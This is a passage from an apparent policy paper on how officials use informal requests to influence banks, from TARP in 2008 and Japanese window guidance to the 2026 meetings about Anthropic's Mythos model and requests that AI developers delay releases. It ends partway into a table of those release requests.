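Officials needed the strong firms as much as the weak ones. If only some had taken the money, investors would have seen which firms needed it and might have pulled their money out of them. Strong firms therefore had to pay dividends on capital they did not want and let investors group them with weaker rivals. But every firm stood to gain if the panic ended. One executive recalled to the auditors that others in the group had called the plan a good idea, and another recalled that some had described the funds as "cheap money".

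The threat appears in the talking points that Paulson's staff prepared. Reason's *Paulson/Bernanke to Banks* reproduces a passage telling the firms that they "need to agree" to both the capital and a guarantee of their debts, and that opting out would leave them "vulnerable and exposed". CNN's *Treasury pressed banks to take bailout* (2009) quotes the document's warning to any firm that still found the capital unappealing: "your regulator will require it in any circumstance". The Treasury did not volunteer this text. The legal group Judicial Watch sued for records of the meeting, and the department at first replied that it had none.

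Witnesses disagree about whether the firms were forced to accept, and a script does not prove what Paulson said in the room. One executive told SIGTARP's auditors that he left with the impression that the firms had no choice. A regulator maintained that officials had strongly encouraged the executives but had not "forced" them. Paulson told the auditors that, if necessary, the government would have made clear that the nine firms had to accept.

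The inequality in the previous section implies that a firm that thought the money cheap would have complied without the threat. The threat probably did change the decision of any strong firm that would rather have declined, because its regulator was at the table and punishment was almost certain. Since no firm refused, we cannot tell how many were in each position. But officials who prepare a threat in advance do not expect the request to be enough, and a firm that hears such a threat has received something close to a company-specific order.

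The meeting achieved what officials wanted. The gap between two interest rates that widens when banks fear lending to each other reached a record 3.41 percentage points on the day of the meeting, then fell sharply. The fall cannot be attributed to the capital alone, because on 14 October regulators also announced a guarantee for new bank debt and details of a programme to buy companies' short-term debt. But Citigroup and Bank of America each needed another $20 billion within months.

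Officials also lost credibility over the meeting. They publicly described all nine firms as healthy, but Paulson later admitted to the auditors that he had worried one might fail. SIGTARP concluded that officials should describe such programmes more carefully.

In December Bank of America's chief executive, Kenneth Lewis, wanted to abandon the purchase of the investment bank Merrill Lynch, whose losses were growing. Paulson testified that he told Lewis the Federal Reserve could remove Bank of America's management and board if it backed out. After this threat, Lewis went through with the purchase, and his bank received the additional $20 billion. But he told the auditors he had also concluded independently that a failed merger would hurt his bank.

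### How far a warning about an AI model is comparable

The emergency requests worked best when a few firms could see for themselves that they faced a shared loss, and each could reduce it with a single action that the others would notice. The authority often took on part of the burden too, as the Bank of England did with its 10% share and the development banks did with their €24.5 billion.

When the Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned bank chiefs about Mythos in April 2026, the setting resembled that of October 2008, with the same two institutions and a similar group of firms. The banks also had a common interest, because a successful attack on one large bank could frighten the customers of the rest. But this time there was no agreement to sign that afternoon. Finding and repairing weak software takes months, and rivals cannot see whether a bank has done it. Each bank benefits from its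 own repairs whatever the others do, so the information in a warning can be useful without the coordination that the lifeboat required. The danger was also less visible than a run on deposits. Most of the banks had to rely on Anthropic and the officials to judge it, although JPMorgan Chase could test Mythos itself as a member of Project Glasswing.

The discount window is the closer precedent if officials go on to ask banks to report the flaws that such a model finds. A bank that reports a serious weakness may look careless, just as a bank that borrowed from the window in 2007 looked short of cash. Reports from a few prominent volunteers are unlikely to change that. Officials would probably do better to copy the auctions and collect reports from many banks at once, without naming any of them.

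Asking developers to hold back a model has less in common with these rescues, because the clearing banks and LTCM's creditors were protecting their own money. A developer that delays a launch loses sales, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. LTCM's rescue also succeeded despite one refusal, but a hold on a dangerous capability might fail if a single developer refused. Officials who ask for a delay therefore have to rely more on a backstop or offer developers something in return.

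## What central banks achieved when they asked for lasting change

Central banks and supervisors have also asked banks to spend months or years lending less, buying their own government's debt, or keeping profits they would have paid to shareholders. A bank that agrees gives up income for as long as the request lasts, and its customers have time to find another lender. In most of these cases the banks did at least part of what officials asked, but officials often got less than they wanted because other lenders took over the business.

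### Stock-market lending in 1929

In the late 1920s many Americans bought shares with money from their brokers, who borrowed it on the "call" market, where a lender could demand repayment at a day's notice. The Federal Reserve Board wanted to stop banks from feeding this market with money they had borrowed from the Fed. Higher interest rates might have done it, but farmers and manufacturers would have had to pay them too. On 6 February 1929 the Board instead warned that a bank had no reasonable claim to Fed loans if it was borrowing to make speculative loans. The economist Irving Fisher (1930), in *The Stock Market Crash*, called the warning "in a sense, epoch-making", because the Board had never before asserted its authority to manage credit in the interests of commerce and business. The regional Reserve Banks then pressed individual banks to cut their stock-market loans, a policy known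 as "direct pressure".

The warning worked for a short time. Time's *Federal Reserve v. Speculation* reported that the Board had scared Wall Street into selling "without taking any radical measures", but added that it might be too early to declare the rising market over.

In late March the interest rate on call loans reached 20%. Charles Mitchell, the president of National City Bank (now Citibank), announced that his bank would lend to the market, and said it had an obligation "paramount to any Federal Reserve warning" to prevent a crisis there. According to Time, he halted a collapse in share prices, and Senator Carter Glass demanded that he resign as a director of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Board did not remove him.

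Not everyone at the Fed regarded this as defiance. A Federal Reserve Board (1935) letter to the Board's governor, Marriner Eccles, maintained that Mitchell's lending had nothing to do with speculation. According to the letter, direct pressure had forced borrowers in Chicago to repay, which drained money from New York to Chicago, and Mitchell and other New York bankers had replaced it. The letter defends the Board's failure to remove Mitchell, so its account is partisan. If it is right, however, direct pressure did have an effect in Chicago, and the strain then appeared in New York.

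Even before the warning, Time had reported that companies and individuals were withdrawing their bank deposits to lend on the call market themselves. Fisher called these "bootleg" loans. The Board had no leverage over the lenders because they didn't borrow from the Fed. When bank money ran short, the call rate rose and lending became more profitable for them. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1929* describes them putting growing sums into brokers' loans, while commercial banks also kept lending to speculators.

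In August the Board allowed the New York Fed to raise its discount rate to 6%, which the New York Fed had sought since February. Share prices peaked in September and crashed in October. The outsiders then rushed to withdraw their money, which had to be replaced, so the risk that the Board had tried to keep out of the banking system returned to it during the crash. How far direct pressure reduced the banks' own lending is uncertain, because the very high call rate was also affecting borrowers.

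### Window guidance in Japan

The Bank of Japan kept up a similar request for more than three decades. Each quarter it told the country's large commercial banks, called city banks, how much they could increase their lending. No law obliged the banks to follow this "window guidance," but they kept close to it during the high-growth years that ended around 1970. *Japan's Monetary Policy Transition, 1955-2005* (Rhodes and Yoshino, 2007) shows that their lending stayed within 1% of the Bank's target in every quarter it charts from those years except one, at the end of 1964.

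The banks had strong reasons to cooperate. The authorities fixed interest rates, so a bank made more money mainly by growing. To grow, it needed cheap loans from the Bank of Japan, which rationed them, and new branches, which the Ministry of Finance had to approve. Larger banks also received larger lending allowances. Rhodes and Yoshino therefore call this "administrative guidance", meaning official directives without a firm basis in law, rather than "moral suasion". Breton and Wintrobe's idea of an exchange of favours fits this arrangement well, though a bank that lost its cheap loans would surely have seen the loss as a punishment.

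Close compliance did not always mean that the request had changed anything. From 1977 the Bank of Japan largely accepted the lending plans that banks submitted. It returned to strict limits in 1979, then accepted the plans completely from 1982 until 1989. Hoshi, Scharfstein and Singleton (1993), in *Japanese Corporate Investment and Bank of Japan Guidance of Commercial Bank Lending*, note that lending matched the guidance between 1985 and 1988 because the guidance was loose. This means c was close to zero in the inequality from "Judging whether a request will be obeyed".

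Economists argued for years about whether the strict periods reduced lending in the economy as a whole. Horiuchi (1977), in *Effectiveness of "Lending Window Operations" as a Restrictive Monetary Policy Measure*, acknowledged that most observers considered the guidance highly effective. He thought that it could not work if it covered only some lenders. Hoshi and colleagues set out his reasoning in four steps:

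1. The Bank of Japan tells the city banks to lend less, and they obey.
2. They now need less money from the market in which banks lend to one another, so the interest rate there falls.
3. Smaller regional banks, which usually have money to spare, earn less by lending it in that market and lend more to companies instead.
4. The process continues until the regional banks have replaced all the loans that the city banks withheld.

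His critics accepted the first three steps but not the last. Eguchi argued that when the interbank rate falls, banks lose less by leaving money idle, so some of it stays in reserve and the regional banks replace only part of the missing lending. Others pointed out that the Bank of Japan lent less to banks when the interbank rate fell, which also shrank the total.

Statistical tests did not settle whether the Bank of Japan's guidance restrained lending. In 1962, Patrick compared how far city banks' loans departed from the Bank's forecast with how far observers would have expected them to depart. The actual gap was 83% of the expected one in the tight period of 1957–58, against 153% in the year before, so he judged the guidance very effective. Horiuchi later examined lending by all private financial institutions from 1963 to 1975 and, after allowing for the interbank rate and companies' demand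 for money, found no significant drop in the periods of strict guidance. Both could be right, because Patrick measured the banks under guidance and Horiuchi measured lenders as a whole.

Hoshi and colleagues studied how window guidance affected borrowers. They argued that a company cannot easily replace its bank, because a new lender knows less about it. If so, window guidance could reduce investment even when other lenders had money available. They followed 126 listed manufacturers from 1978 to 1983. Of these, 103 belonged to a keiretsu, a group of companies linked by shareholdings and usually by a common bank, and 23 were independent. In 1979–80, when window guidance was strict, an independent firm whose cash flow fell by 100 yen cut its investment by about 76 yen, while keiretsu firms made no statistically detectable cut. Over all six years, independent firms cut investment by only 37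 yen for the same fall in cash flow.

This suggests that lenders protected their closest customers and that the restraint fell on companies without such ties. The sample of independent firms is small, though. The effect was also stronger in the financial year that ended in March 1979, when strict guidance had been in force for only three months, than in the year after. Hoshi and colleagues admit that this timing casts some doubt on whether monetary policy explains the effect.

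Hoshi and colleagues also studied the whole economy, using the share of industrial loans that came from lenders under guidance as a sign of how tight the guidance was. When this share rose unexpectedly, manufacturers' stock of buildings and equipment grew faster for about five quarters, even after allowing for changes in the interbank rate. But between April 1979 and April 1980 the Bank of Japan also raised its discount rate by 5.5 percentage points. City banks borrowed heavily from the Bank, so the rise alone could have reduced their share of lending. Hoshi and colleagues conclude cautiously that window guidance had "some independent effects".

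Other lenders took part of the business. In late 1979 and early 1980, loans by insurance companies, which were outside the guidance, grew fastest while the growth of bank loans slowed. In 1973 the Bank of Japan had extended its guidance to virtually all the institutions that dealt with it, including the larger foreign banks, but the guidance could not reach the bond market. Banks and insurers held 97% of Japanese corporate debt in 1970 but only 60% in 1990, after the Ministry of Finance had relaxed its limits on bonds.

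The banks themselves also evaded the guidance. According to Rhodes and Yoshino, they set up lending companies, called *jusen*, partly to get round it. Many of these companies lent to property developers and collapsed in the 1990s, and the government used public money to cover some of the losses. Hoshi and colleagues report that by 1990 each of the biggest city banks had about 1 trillion yen in "latent loans", which it took off its books at the end of every quarter to appear to comply. The Bank of Japan knew of the practice, and that year it told the banks to halve these loans by March 1991 and eliminate them two years later.

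The Bank made the request to cut latent loans during its last attempt at strict guidance, when it was trying to control inflation and money supply growth. In the final quarter of 1990 it cut the twelve city banks' net lending by more than 30% from a year earlier. In June 1991 it announced that it would stop using window guidance, although Rhodes and Yoshino date the formal end to 1990. *Effectiveness of Window Guidance and Financial Environment* (2010), by the Bank of Japan economists Fukumoto, Higashi and colleagues, attributes the decline of window guidance to financial liberalisation, which had opened channels that the guidance did not reach, and to a low discount rate in the late 1980s. The economists thought that window guidance was working in China in 2010 perhaps only because such channels had not yet developed there.

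### Leveraged lending in the United States

A leveraged loan is a large loan to a company that will have a lot of debt relative to its income, often to pay for a takeover. In March 2013 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued supervisory guidance on how banks should handle these loans. They wrote that total debt of more than six times a borrower's annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation raised concerns in most industries. If a borrower could repay at least half its debt within five to seven years, they treated that as evidence that it could afford the loan.

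Kim, Plosser and Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied the response to the guidance in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (2017). They compared the largest banks, which supervisors watch most closely, with other banks and non-bank lenders. The guidance mainly affected the largest banks, which cut back only after the agencies clarified what they expected. The agencies did this in November 2014, about 20 months after the guidance, by publishing answers to frequently asked questions. These answers left banks less room to interpret the guidance generously and gave examiners a clearer standard to apply.

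Non-banks took over much of the leveraged lending. Kim and colleagues found no sign that the non-banks lent less carefully than the banks had, but the non-banks borrowed more from banks to fund the new loans. Some of the risk therefore returned to the banks, hence the "revolving door" in the paper's title. The guidance reduced banks' leveraged lending, but the researchers were less sure that it had made the financial system safer.

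The agencies described their guidance as non-binding and had never submitted it to Congress. In October 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reviewed it at the request of Senator Pat Toomey. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017) agreed that the guidance was a general statement of policy and did not set a "binding norm", but concluded that it was still a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to submit rules to Congress before they take effect and lets Congress overturn them. The agencies had argued that the guidance itself said it was not a rule, and GAO replied that an agency's own label does not decide the question. "Who answers for an informal request" discusses what such guidance means for accountability.

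Bank examiners went on enforcing the guidance after the 2017 decision, according to Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025). On 5 December 2025, the OCC announced in *Leveraged Lending* that it and the FDIC were withdrawing the guidance and the 2014 answers. The Federal Reserve had not yet followed when the law firm White & Case wrote *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

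American Banker's *OCC, FDIC scrap 2013 post-crisis leveraged-loan guidance* quotes the two agencies as saying that the guidance had caused a significant drop in banks' share of the market and pushed the lending "outside of the regulatory perimeter". The agencies were justifying a decision to loosen supervision, and they probably overstated the guidance's effect. Investment funds had other reasons to expand their lending over those twelve years, including investors' search for higher returns while interest rates were low. The timing that Kim and colleagues found is better evidence that the guidance moved some lending away from banks.

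Banks are still exposed to loans they no longer make, because they lend to the funds that make them. *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026) reports a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston finding that bank lending to private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, has grown over the past decade. In October 2026 the Fed was questioning Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks about how they valued private-credit loans and how much they stood to lose, according to *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (Dimauro, 2026).

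### Buying bonds and keeping profits

When officials ask banks to lend less, customers who are turned away look for another lender. Officials have had an easier time when they asked for something that no outsider could undo.

Ongena, Popov and Van Horen found that during the euro area's debt crisis, domestic banks bought more of their own government's bonds than foreign banks did in the months when that government most needed buyers. A hint from a finance ministry may have been enough, and the banks had no reason to evade the pressure because the bonds paid high interest and regulators treated them as risk-free. The pressure eased after the European Central Bank (ECB) promised in the summer of 2012 to support governments that could not borrow on reasonable terms.

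The purchases made the banks and their governments more dependent on each other. A government in trouble may have to rescue its banks, and banks that hold many of its bonds will need rescuing sooner. Greece showed the danger in March 2012, when it cut the face value of its privately held bonds by more than half. Greek banks lost much of their capital, and the state had to borrow from other euro-area countries to restore it. This request achieved its immediate aim but left the banks weaker, which their supervisors should have been trying to prevent.

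In 2020 supervisors wanted banks to keep enough capital to absorb pandemic losses and continue lending. On 27 March the ECB recommended that euro-area banks pay no dividends until at least October. Four days later the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, asked the largest British banks to cancel dividends they had already announced, and said it was ready to use its powers if they did not. They all agreed immediately. Nearly all the large euro-area banks also followed the ECB's recommendation.

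The request was costly for the banks. HSBC's shares fell sharply in Hong Kong, where many small investors relied on its dividend and some threatened to sue. But the request treated competitors alike, and anyone could see whether a bank had paid. It also mostly postponed the payments rather than cancelling them. The ECB extended its recommendation in July 2020, replaced it with a tight limit in December and let that lapse at the end of September 2021. Within days, the Dutch bank ING began returning the money it had set aside for its 2019 dividend. The US Federal Reserve instead imposed binding limits on large banks' dividends in June 2020.

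### Separating a request from what would have happened anyway

Researchers cannot see what banks would have done without a request, or what an AI developer that delayed a model would have done without a call from officials. Comparing behaviour before and after a request is a poor guide, because officials tend to ask when something is already unusual. Rhodes and Yoshino found that the Bank of Japan tightened its guidance when bank lending was growing fast. Unusually fast growth may slow by itself, and the slowdown would then be wrongly attributed to the request. Officials likewise approach a developer when a model alarms them, which is also when the developer has most reason to be careful.

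One way to estimate the effect of official pressure is to compare firms that officials pressed with firms they did not. Ongena, Popov and Van Horen used foreign banks as the comparison group, and Kim, Plosser and Santos used smaller banks and non-banks. The method can mislead if business moves from one group to the other. Suppose banks and non-banks each make 100 risky loans a year. Supervisors press the banks, and the next year the banks make 80 and the non-banks 120. The difference between the groups is 40, twice what the banks cut, although the total number of risky loans has not changed. Similarly, if an AI developer delays a launch and some of its customers move to a rival, comparing the two companies' sales would exaggerate the effect of the delay.

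The evidence is better when firms did not choose the timing. Ongena and colleagues used the dates on which governments had to replace old debt. The answers published in 2014 help in a similar way, since an economic trend pushing banks out of leveraged lending would be unlikely to start in the month that supervisors clarified their guidance. Officials have so far made their AI requests just before particular launches, so researchers have nothing comparable to study.

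A firm's own plans are the most direct evidence of what it would have done without a request. British banks had announced their 2019 dividends before the Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to them, so their case is as clear as that of U.S. Steel. Patrick's comparison of expected and actual lending in Japan was an early attempt at this kind of analysis. Before asking a developer for a delay, an official could ask it to write down its planned launch date and first users. Without that record, even the official may not know later what the request achieved.

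Officials have to record planned launch dates before developers expect a request to delay. If developers learn that officials measure restraint against those dates, they have a reason to set early dates and then give them up. Japanese banks had a similar incentive to grow, because larger banks received larger allowances.

These methods measure whether firms did what officials asked. Hoshi and colleagues also examined whether manufacturers invested less, because the Bank of Japan sought to limit city banks' lending in order to slow the economy. For a model with dangerous hacking abilities, the equivalent test is whether attackers obtained the same abilities elsewhere during the delay, which launch dates do not show.

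### Where requests held and where they leaked

Banks complied most when supervisors watched them closely, when the request was specific enough to check and when the business could not easily go elsewhere. Window guidance met all three conditions in the 1960s. So did the dividend recommendations in 2020, since a bank's shareholders can't collect its dividend from another company. The leveraged lending guidance of 2013 at first met only the condition of close supervision. Answers published in 2014 made it specific enough to check, after which the large banks complied and the loans moved elsewhere. In 1929, direct pressure had only a weak influence on the banks and none on the companies that lent alongside them.

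Three results fit this pattern badly. Mitchell sat on the board of the New York Fed and still defied the Board in Washington, so closeness to the authority does not guarantee compliance if the authority will not punish a refusal. The euro-area banks bought bonds although nobody seems to have given them a specific instruction, so a hint may be enough for weak banks that owe favours. Japanese window guidance in 1979–80 probably reduced some companies' investment although insurers were free to lend, so a request to banks can work even when companies can borrow elsewhere. The size of the effect depends on how well other lenders can replace the banks.

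Officials have no examiners inside AI developers, so they depend more than central banks did on making specific requests. A request about a launch date leaves little to interpret. A request to be careful about who uses a model is vague, as the 2013 guidance was, and officials will probably have to clarify it before companies change much. Users can also turn to open-weight and foreign models, as borrowers turned to insurers and investment funds. A hacker may find these models a closer substitute for a restricted one than a Japanese manufacturer found an insurer's loan for a bank's.

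Banks that had agreed to hold back also funded firms that had not. Japanese banks created the *jusen*, and American banks lent to the funds that replaced them in leveraged lending. An AI developer could do something similar without meaning to. If it withholds a model from the public but lets trusted partners build it into their products, outsiders may gain much of the capability through those products, and officials who check only the launch date will not notice.

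## Calling in the users: the bank meeting of April 2026

Officials worried about a new model can also turn to the firms that would use it or have to defend themselves against it. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell spoke to bank chiefs about the model.

A meeting like this can change what a firm does without any threat if it changes what the firm believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank thinks the chance of a serious breach this year is 1% and that a breach would cost it $2 billion. Repairs that would halve the chance are worth $10 million to the bank, so it won't spend $30 million on them. If officials persuade its chief executive that the chance is really 5%, the same repairs are worth $50 million, and the bank will choose to pay for them. The officials have raised the bank's estimate of b in the inequality from "Judging whether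 a request will be obeyed". This wouldn't work on a bank that already believed the higher figure.

### Who came and what they heard

Kevin Hassett gave the first on-the-record account of the meeting, saying that Bessent and Powell had made sure the bankers knew of the risks. Bessent gave his own on 13 April in an onstage interview, which Semafor's *Bessent* (2026) reproduces. He complained that the press had "overdramatized" the meeting, and said that the chief executives "happened to be in town" and he had wanted "their thoughts on the way forward". The same day, David Solomon of Goldman Sachs told investment analysts that the group had gone to the Treasury about cybersecurity before and that there was "nothing new in that focus", according to Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*.

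The rest of the account comes mainly from anonymous sources, who told Bloomberg that Bessent and Powell had summoned Solomon and the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, and that Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not come. Many of the executives were in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which The Hill's *Bessent summons bank executives over Anthropic cyber risk* (2026) describes as an advocacy organisation of the country's eight largest banks. The timing of the Forum's meeting therefore affected who could attend at short notice.

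Officials told the banks to take Mythos seriously and encouraged them to run it against their own systems, but did not mention any specific threat, according to unnamed people cited in Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If that is right, officials made a request as well as sharing information. Bessent's public account does not mention the request.

Financial institutions had themselves warned the Treasury that advanced models could endanger critical systems, including Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's network for large payments, according to people familiar with the talks (Mueller 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*). Fedwire moved more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and private alternatives could not carry all of it. Banks, the Treasury and the Fed had been working on substitutes for years. So at least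 some of the bankers knew a good deal about the danger before Bessent called them in.

### What the banks did next

Anthropic announced Mythos together with Project Glasswing, its restricted preview for defenders. *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a client memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, says that about 40 organisations were in the project and that Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic named.

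Within a week, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing Mythos too, according to Insurance Journal's unnamed sources. Bessent and Powell had summoned the heads of all four banks. By 16 April, BNY was testing new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

The banks have been vague about the results. Solomon confirmed that Goldman had Mythos and said it was "accelerating" its spending on security, but he gave no amount or count of flaws in the remarks that Constellation Research quotes. Dimon told analysts that Mythos "does create additional vulnerabilities" but that JPMorgan was very well protected. He sounded more worried on 5 May, when he called the danger "very high risk" at an Anthropic event and estimated his bank could deal with the flaws in its own applications in "a year or so", according to American Banker's *Mythos is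 'very high risk'*.

At the same event Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that other AI companies were about three months behind Anthropic and that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind. He thought the world had roughly that long to repair its software. Amodei has a commercial interest in describing his company as ahead, but if he was even approximately right, the largest American bank would still have been making repairs when other companies had models like Mythos. He also said that Anthropic had identified tens of thousands of vulnerabilities and that only a small fraction had been fixed. Finding flaws had become much faster than repairing them, so a bank that agreed to test the model still had the harder part of the work to do.

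### Whether the meeting caused it

The timing suggests that the meeting mattered, because four banks whose chiefs the officials had summoned were testing Mythos within days. But Anthropic announced the model on the day of the meeting, and the announcement alone might have led the banks to seek access. JPMorgan is the clearest example, since it was testing Mythos even though Dimon had missed the meeting.

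Australia provides a rough comparison, since its boards had no meeting with Bessent. In the summer, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which polices markets, asked several hundred firms how they were preparing. Many said Anthropic's own blog post about Mythos was what caught their board's attention, according to the regulators' *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026). British banks also wanted the model, though no American official had recommended it to them.

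The meeting may have affected Anthropic's willingness to offer Mythos to banks more than the banks' interest in it. A bank could test the model only if Anthropic gave it access. American banks got access within days of their government's encouragement, while most British banks were still waiting in July. The meeting is a plausible explanation for this difference, but Anthropic may simply have started with customers in its home country. Testing the explanation would require knowing which banks had asked Anthropic for access before 7 April. Bessent and Powell could have asked the executives this at the start of the meeting.

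A Treasury secretary can also help a bank's security team get its chief executive's support, which the team needs if it wants to stop other work for six months to repair old software. Counting testers would miss this effect. Solomon described Goldman's extra spending as part of an existing programme, so the most likely effect at his bank is that work happened sooner.

### A supplier the Treasury had dropped

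Bessent was encouraging banks to use Anthropic's products, although he had announced five weeks before the meeting that the Treasury would stop using them. He had been acting on a presidential directive issued during a dispute over limits on the military's use of the company's models. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the company was contesting in court.

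The two positions can be reconciled with some effort, since a government may refuse to buy from a company and still want banks to know what its product can do to them. Asked on 13 April whether he would work with Anthropic, Bessent replied "of course". He described the quarrel as a specific issue with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, and said the Treasury would work with the company to the extent that the market used its models widely.

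The contradiction gave a bank's lawyers reason to hesitate over a contract with a company that the government had blacklisted. Some of the people who spoke to Bloomberg took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system, not the administration's quarrel with the company. The meeting may have reassured banks that officials would not hold the purchase against them, which would lower c, the cost of complying.

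### Who was not in the room

Smaller banks were not at the meeting. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in late April that banks "of all sizes" were concerned about access to Mythos, according to Banking Dive. They also could not rely on the regulators' guidance on testing mathematical models, because the Fed and two other agencies had recently clarified that it did not cover generative AI. Bowman said the Fed was still refining its approach.

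The meeting also left out the industries that banks depend on. Dimon said that banks were well protected but that "everything that banks rely on" might not be. Amodei worried about ransomware in schools and hospitals. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, defended starting with finance because banks are closely connected and work in real time, so an attack on one can quickly damage confidence in the rest. This is a good reason to call the banks first, but it doesn't explain why power companies shouldn't be called next.

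Press coverage spread some of the warning beyond the meeting. On 15 April Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies in general to patch software faster, check their suppliers and restrict access to their systems, citing the urgency of the Treasury meeting as a reason. The firm admitted that none of this advice was new.

Foreign banks had the most obvious complaint. On 16 April Anthropic's UK head expected to give British financial institutions access to Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). On 29 May they still had none. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing but the matter had been "somewhat caught up" in the US administration's process (Milliken, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*). By then the White House had opposed wider access. OpenAI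 offered nine large British banks its own security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, which the UK AI Security Institute had found to perform similarly (Kleinman, *UK banks blocked from cyber AI tool Mythos get offer*). In mid-July only a few banks in Britain had Mythos, mainly the local arms of American lenders, a government adviser told Seers (*UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*).

Besides objecting to the delay, Bailey argued that banks are so interconnected that a government cannot protect its financial system by dealing only with its own banks. As chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, he wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 31 August. He asked governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment" as a priority (FSB, 2026). Seers reports that he also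 warned that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. Bailey wanted financial firms to repair flaws faster and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning from empty machines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026).

The FSB cannot compel anyone, so the letter is itself moral suasion. The government it most needed to persuade was the one controlling access to Mythos. The FSB promised only to consider what steps it could take.

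### Choices for an organiser

Four other countries responded to Mythos within about three weeks of the Treasury meeting, and made different choices.

| Country | First step | Who took part | What the public learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Meeting, 7 April | Heads of the largest banks | Nothing until the press reported it | Fed still refining its approach in late April |
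| Canada | Meeting, 10 April | A standing group of large banks, payment operators and authorities | Officials confirmed the meeting | Regulator shared threat information but planned no quick change to its guidelines |
| United Kingdom | Meeting, 22 April | A standing group of firms and authorities | A joint statement | Wider meeting in May, then written advice |
| Japan | Meeting, 24 April | Three largest banks, the stock exchange and authorities | Minister confirmed it beforehand and took questions after | Working group from 14 May |
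| Australia | Letter, 30 April | Every firm that APRA supervises | The full letter | Nine roundtables, then published findings |

An organiser has to weigh speed against reach when deciding whom to invite. Canada avoided much of this problem because the central bank already ran a suitable group. Any member can ask for a meeting, according to the Bank of Canada's *Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group*, but the group's banks are all large. Japan began with its three "megabanks" and added other participants within 20 days. The Financial Services Agency's *Working Group* notice (2026) lists associations of regional and cooperative banks, software suppliers such as Fujitsu and NTT Data, and the local arm of Anthropic. Katayama had said in April that the IT industry would have to distribute the patches, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister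 of Finance* (2026). Small banks usually buy their software, so a meeting that includes their suppliers may help them more than one that includes their chief executives.

Australia reached the most firms, with more than 380 at its roundtables, but these did not start until June. Some of the larger firms then arranged workshops for smaller ones. An official who needs to act quickly could follow Japan's example and meet the largest banks first, with a date already set for everyone else.

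Officials must also decide how much to disclose. They can describe a kind of attack without naming the flaws that make it possible, and they have good reason to stop there while most of those flaws remain unfixed. Japan published the names of its working group's members but kept the discussions secret. A wide audience makes secrecy harder. Anthropic agreed in May to brief FSB members at Bailey's request, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. Those members include China. Banks that share details with each other may break competition law, so the Australian regulators told them how to apply for an exemption.

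Announcing the meeting is usually better than letting it leak. The US Treasury said nothing, and the first reports described an urgent summons that Bessent spent the following week playing down. Katayama confirmed the Japanese meeting two days before it took place. Afterwards she was frank about how little anyone yet knew, and she doubted that governments could stop such models from spreading. But a public statement can reassure too much. On 22 April the British group said the industry was "prepared for these developments", as James (2026) reported for Reuters. In May the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the UK Treasury warned that firms that had neglected basic security would become increasingly exposed.

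Officials can ask banks to use a particular tool or to achieve a particular result. Encouraging banks to run Mythos was specific, but it helped only the banks that could get the model, and it gave Anthropic a valuable endorsement. It also depended on other departments not restricting the model. Anthropic withdrew Mythos on 12 June to comply with the Commerce Department's order and restored access on 1 July, according to FStech's *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving civilians 'ballistic missiles'*. The British and Australian regulators asked for results, such as faster repairs and tested recovery plans, which a bank can pursue with any supplier's model or with none. In its letter to industry, APRA (2026) called its approach "technology and vendor agnostic".

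Follow-up matters most, and bank supervisors can check repairs that outsiders never see. APRA told firms that it would take stronger supervisory action if they failed to manage the risk, and pursue enforcement where appropriate. Bailey (2026) writes in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* that the Bank of England already makes banks prove their defences through stress tests and simulated attacks. The European Central Bank went furthest in July, ordering euro-area banks to prepare by 31 October plans against AI-driven attacks, FStech reports.

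An organiser can keep the arrangement voluntary and still set a date and ask each bank for one number, such as the share of its serious flaws that it repairs within 30 days. Each bank should also give the figure for the month before the meeting, to show whether repairs became faster. It should also report how many flaws it found, since a bank that stopped looking for them could otherwise score well.

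## Asking a developer to hold back a release

Officials wanted the banks to do more about Mythos, and they wanted the companies that build such models to release them to fewer users or launch them later. The US government sought such limits or delays three times between April and June 2026. Two of the attempts were requests, and the third was the binding order against Anthropic.

| | More users for Mythos | Launch of GPT-5.6 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
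|---|---|---|---|
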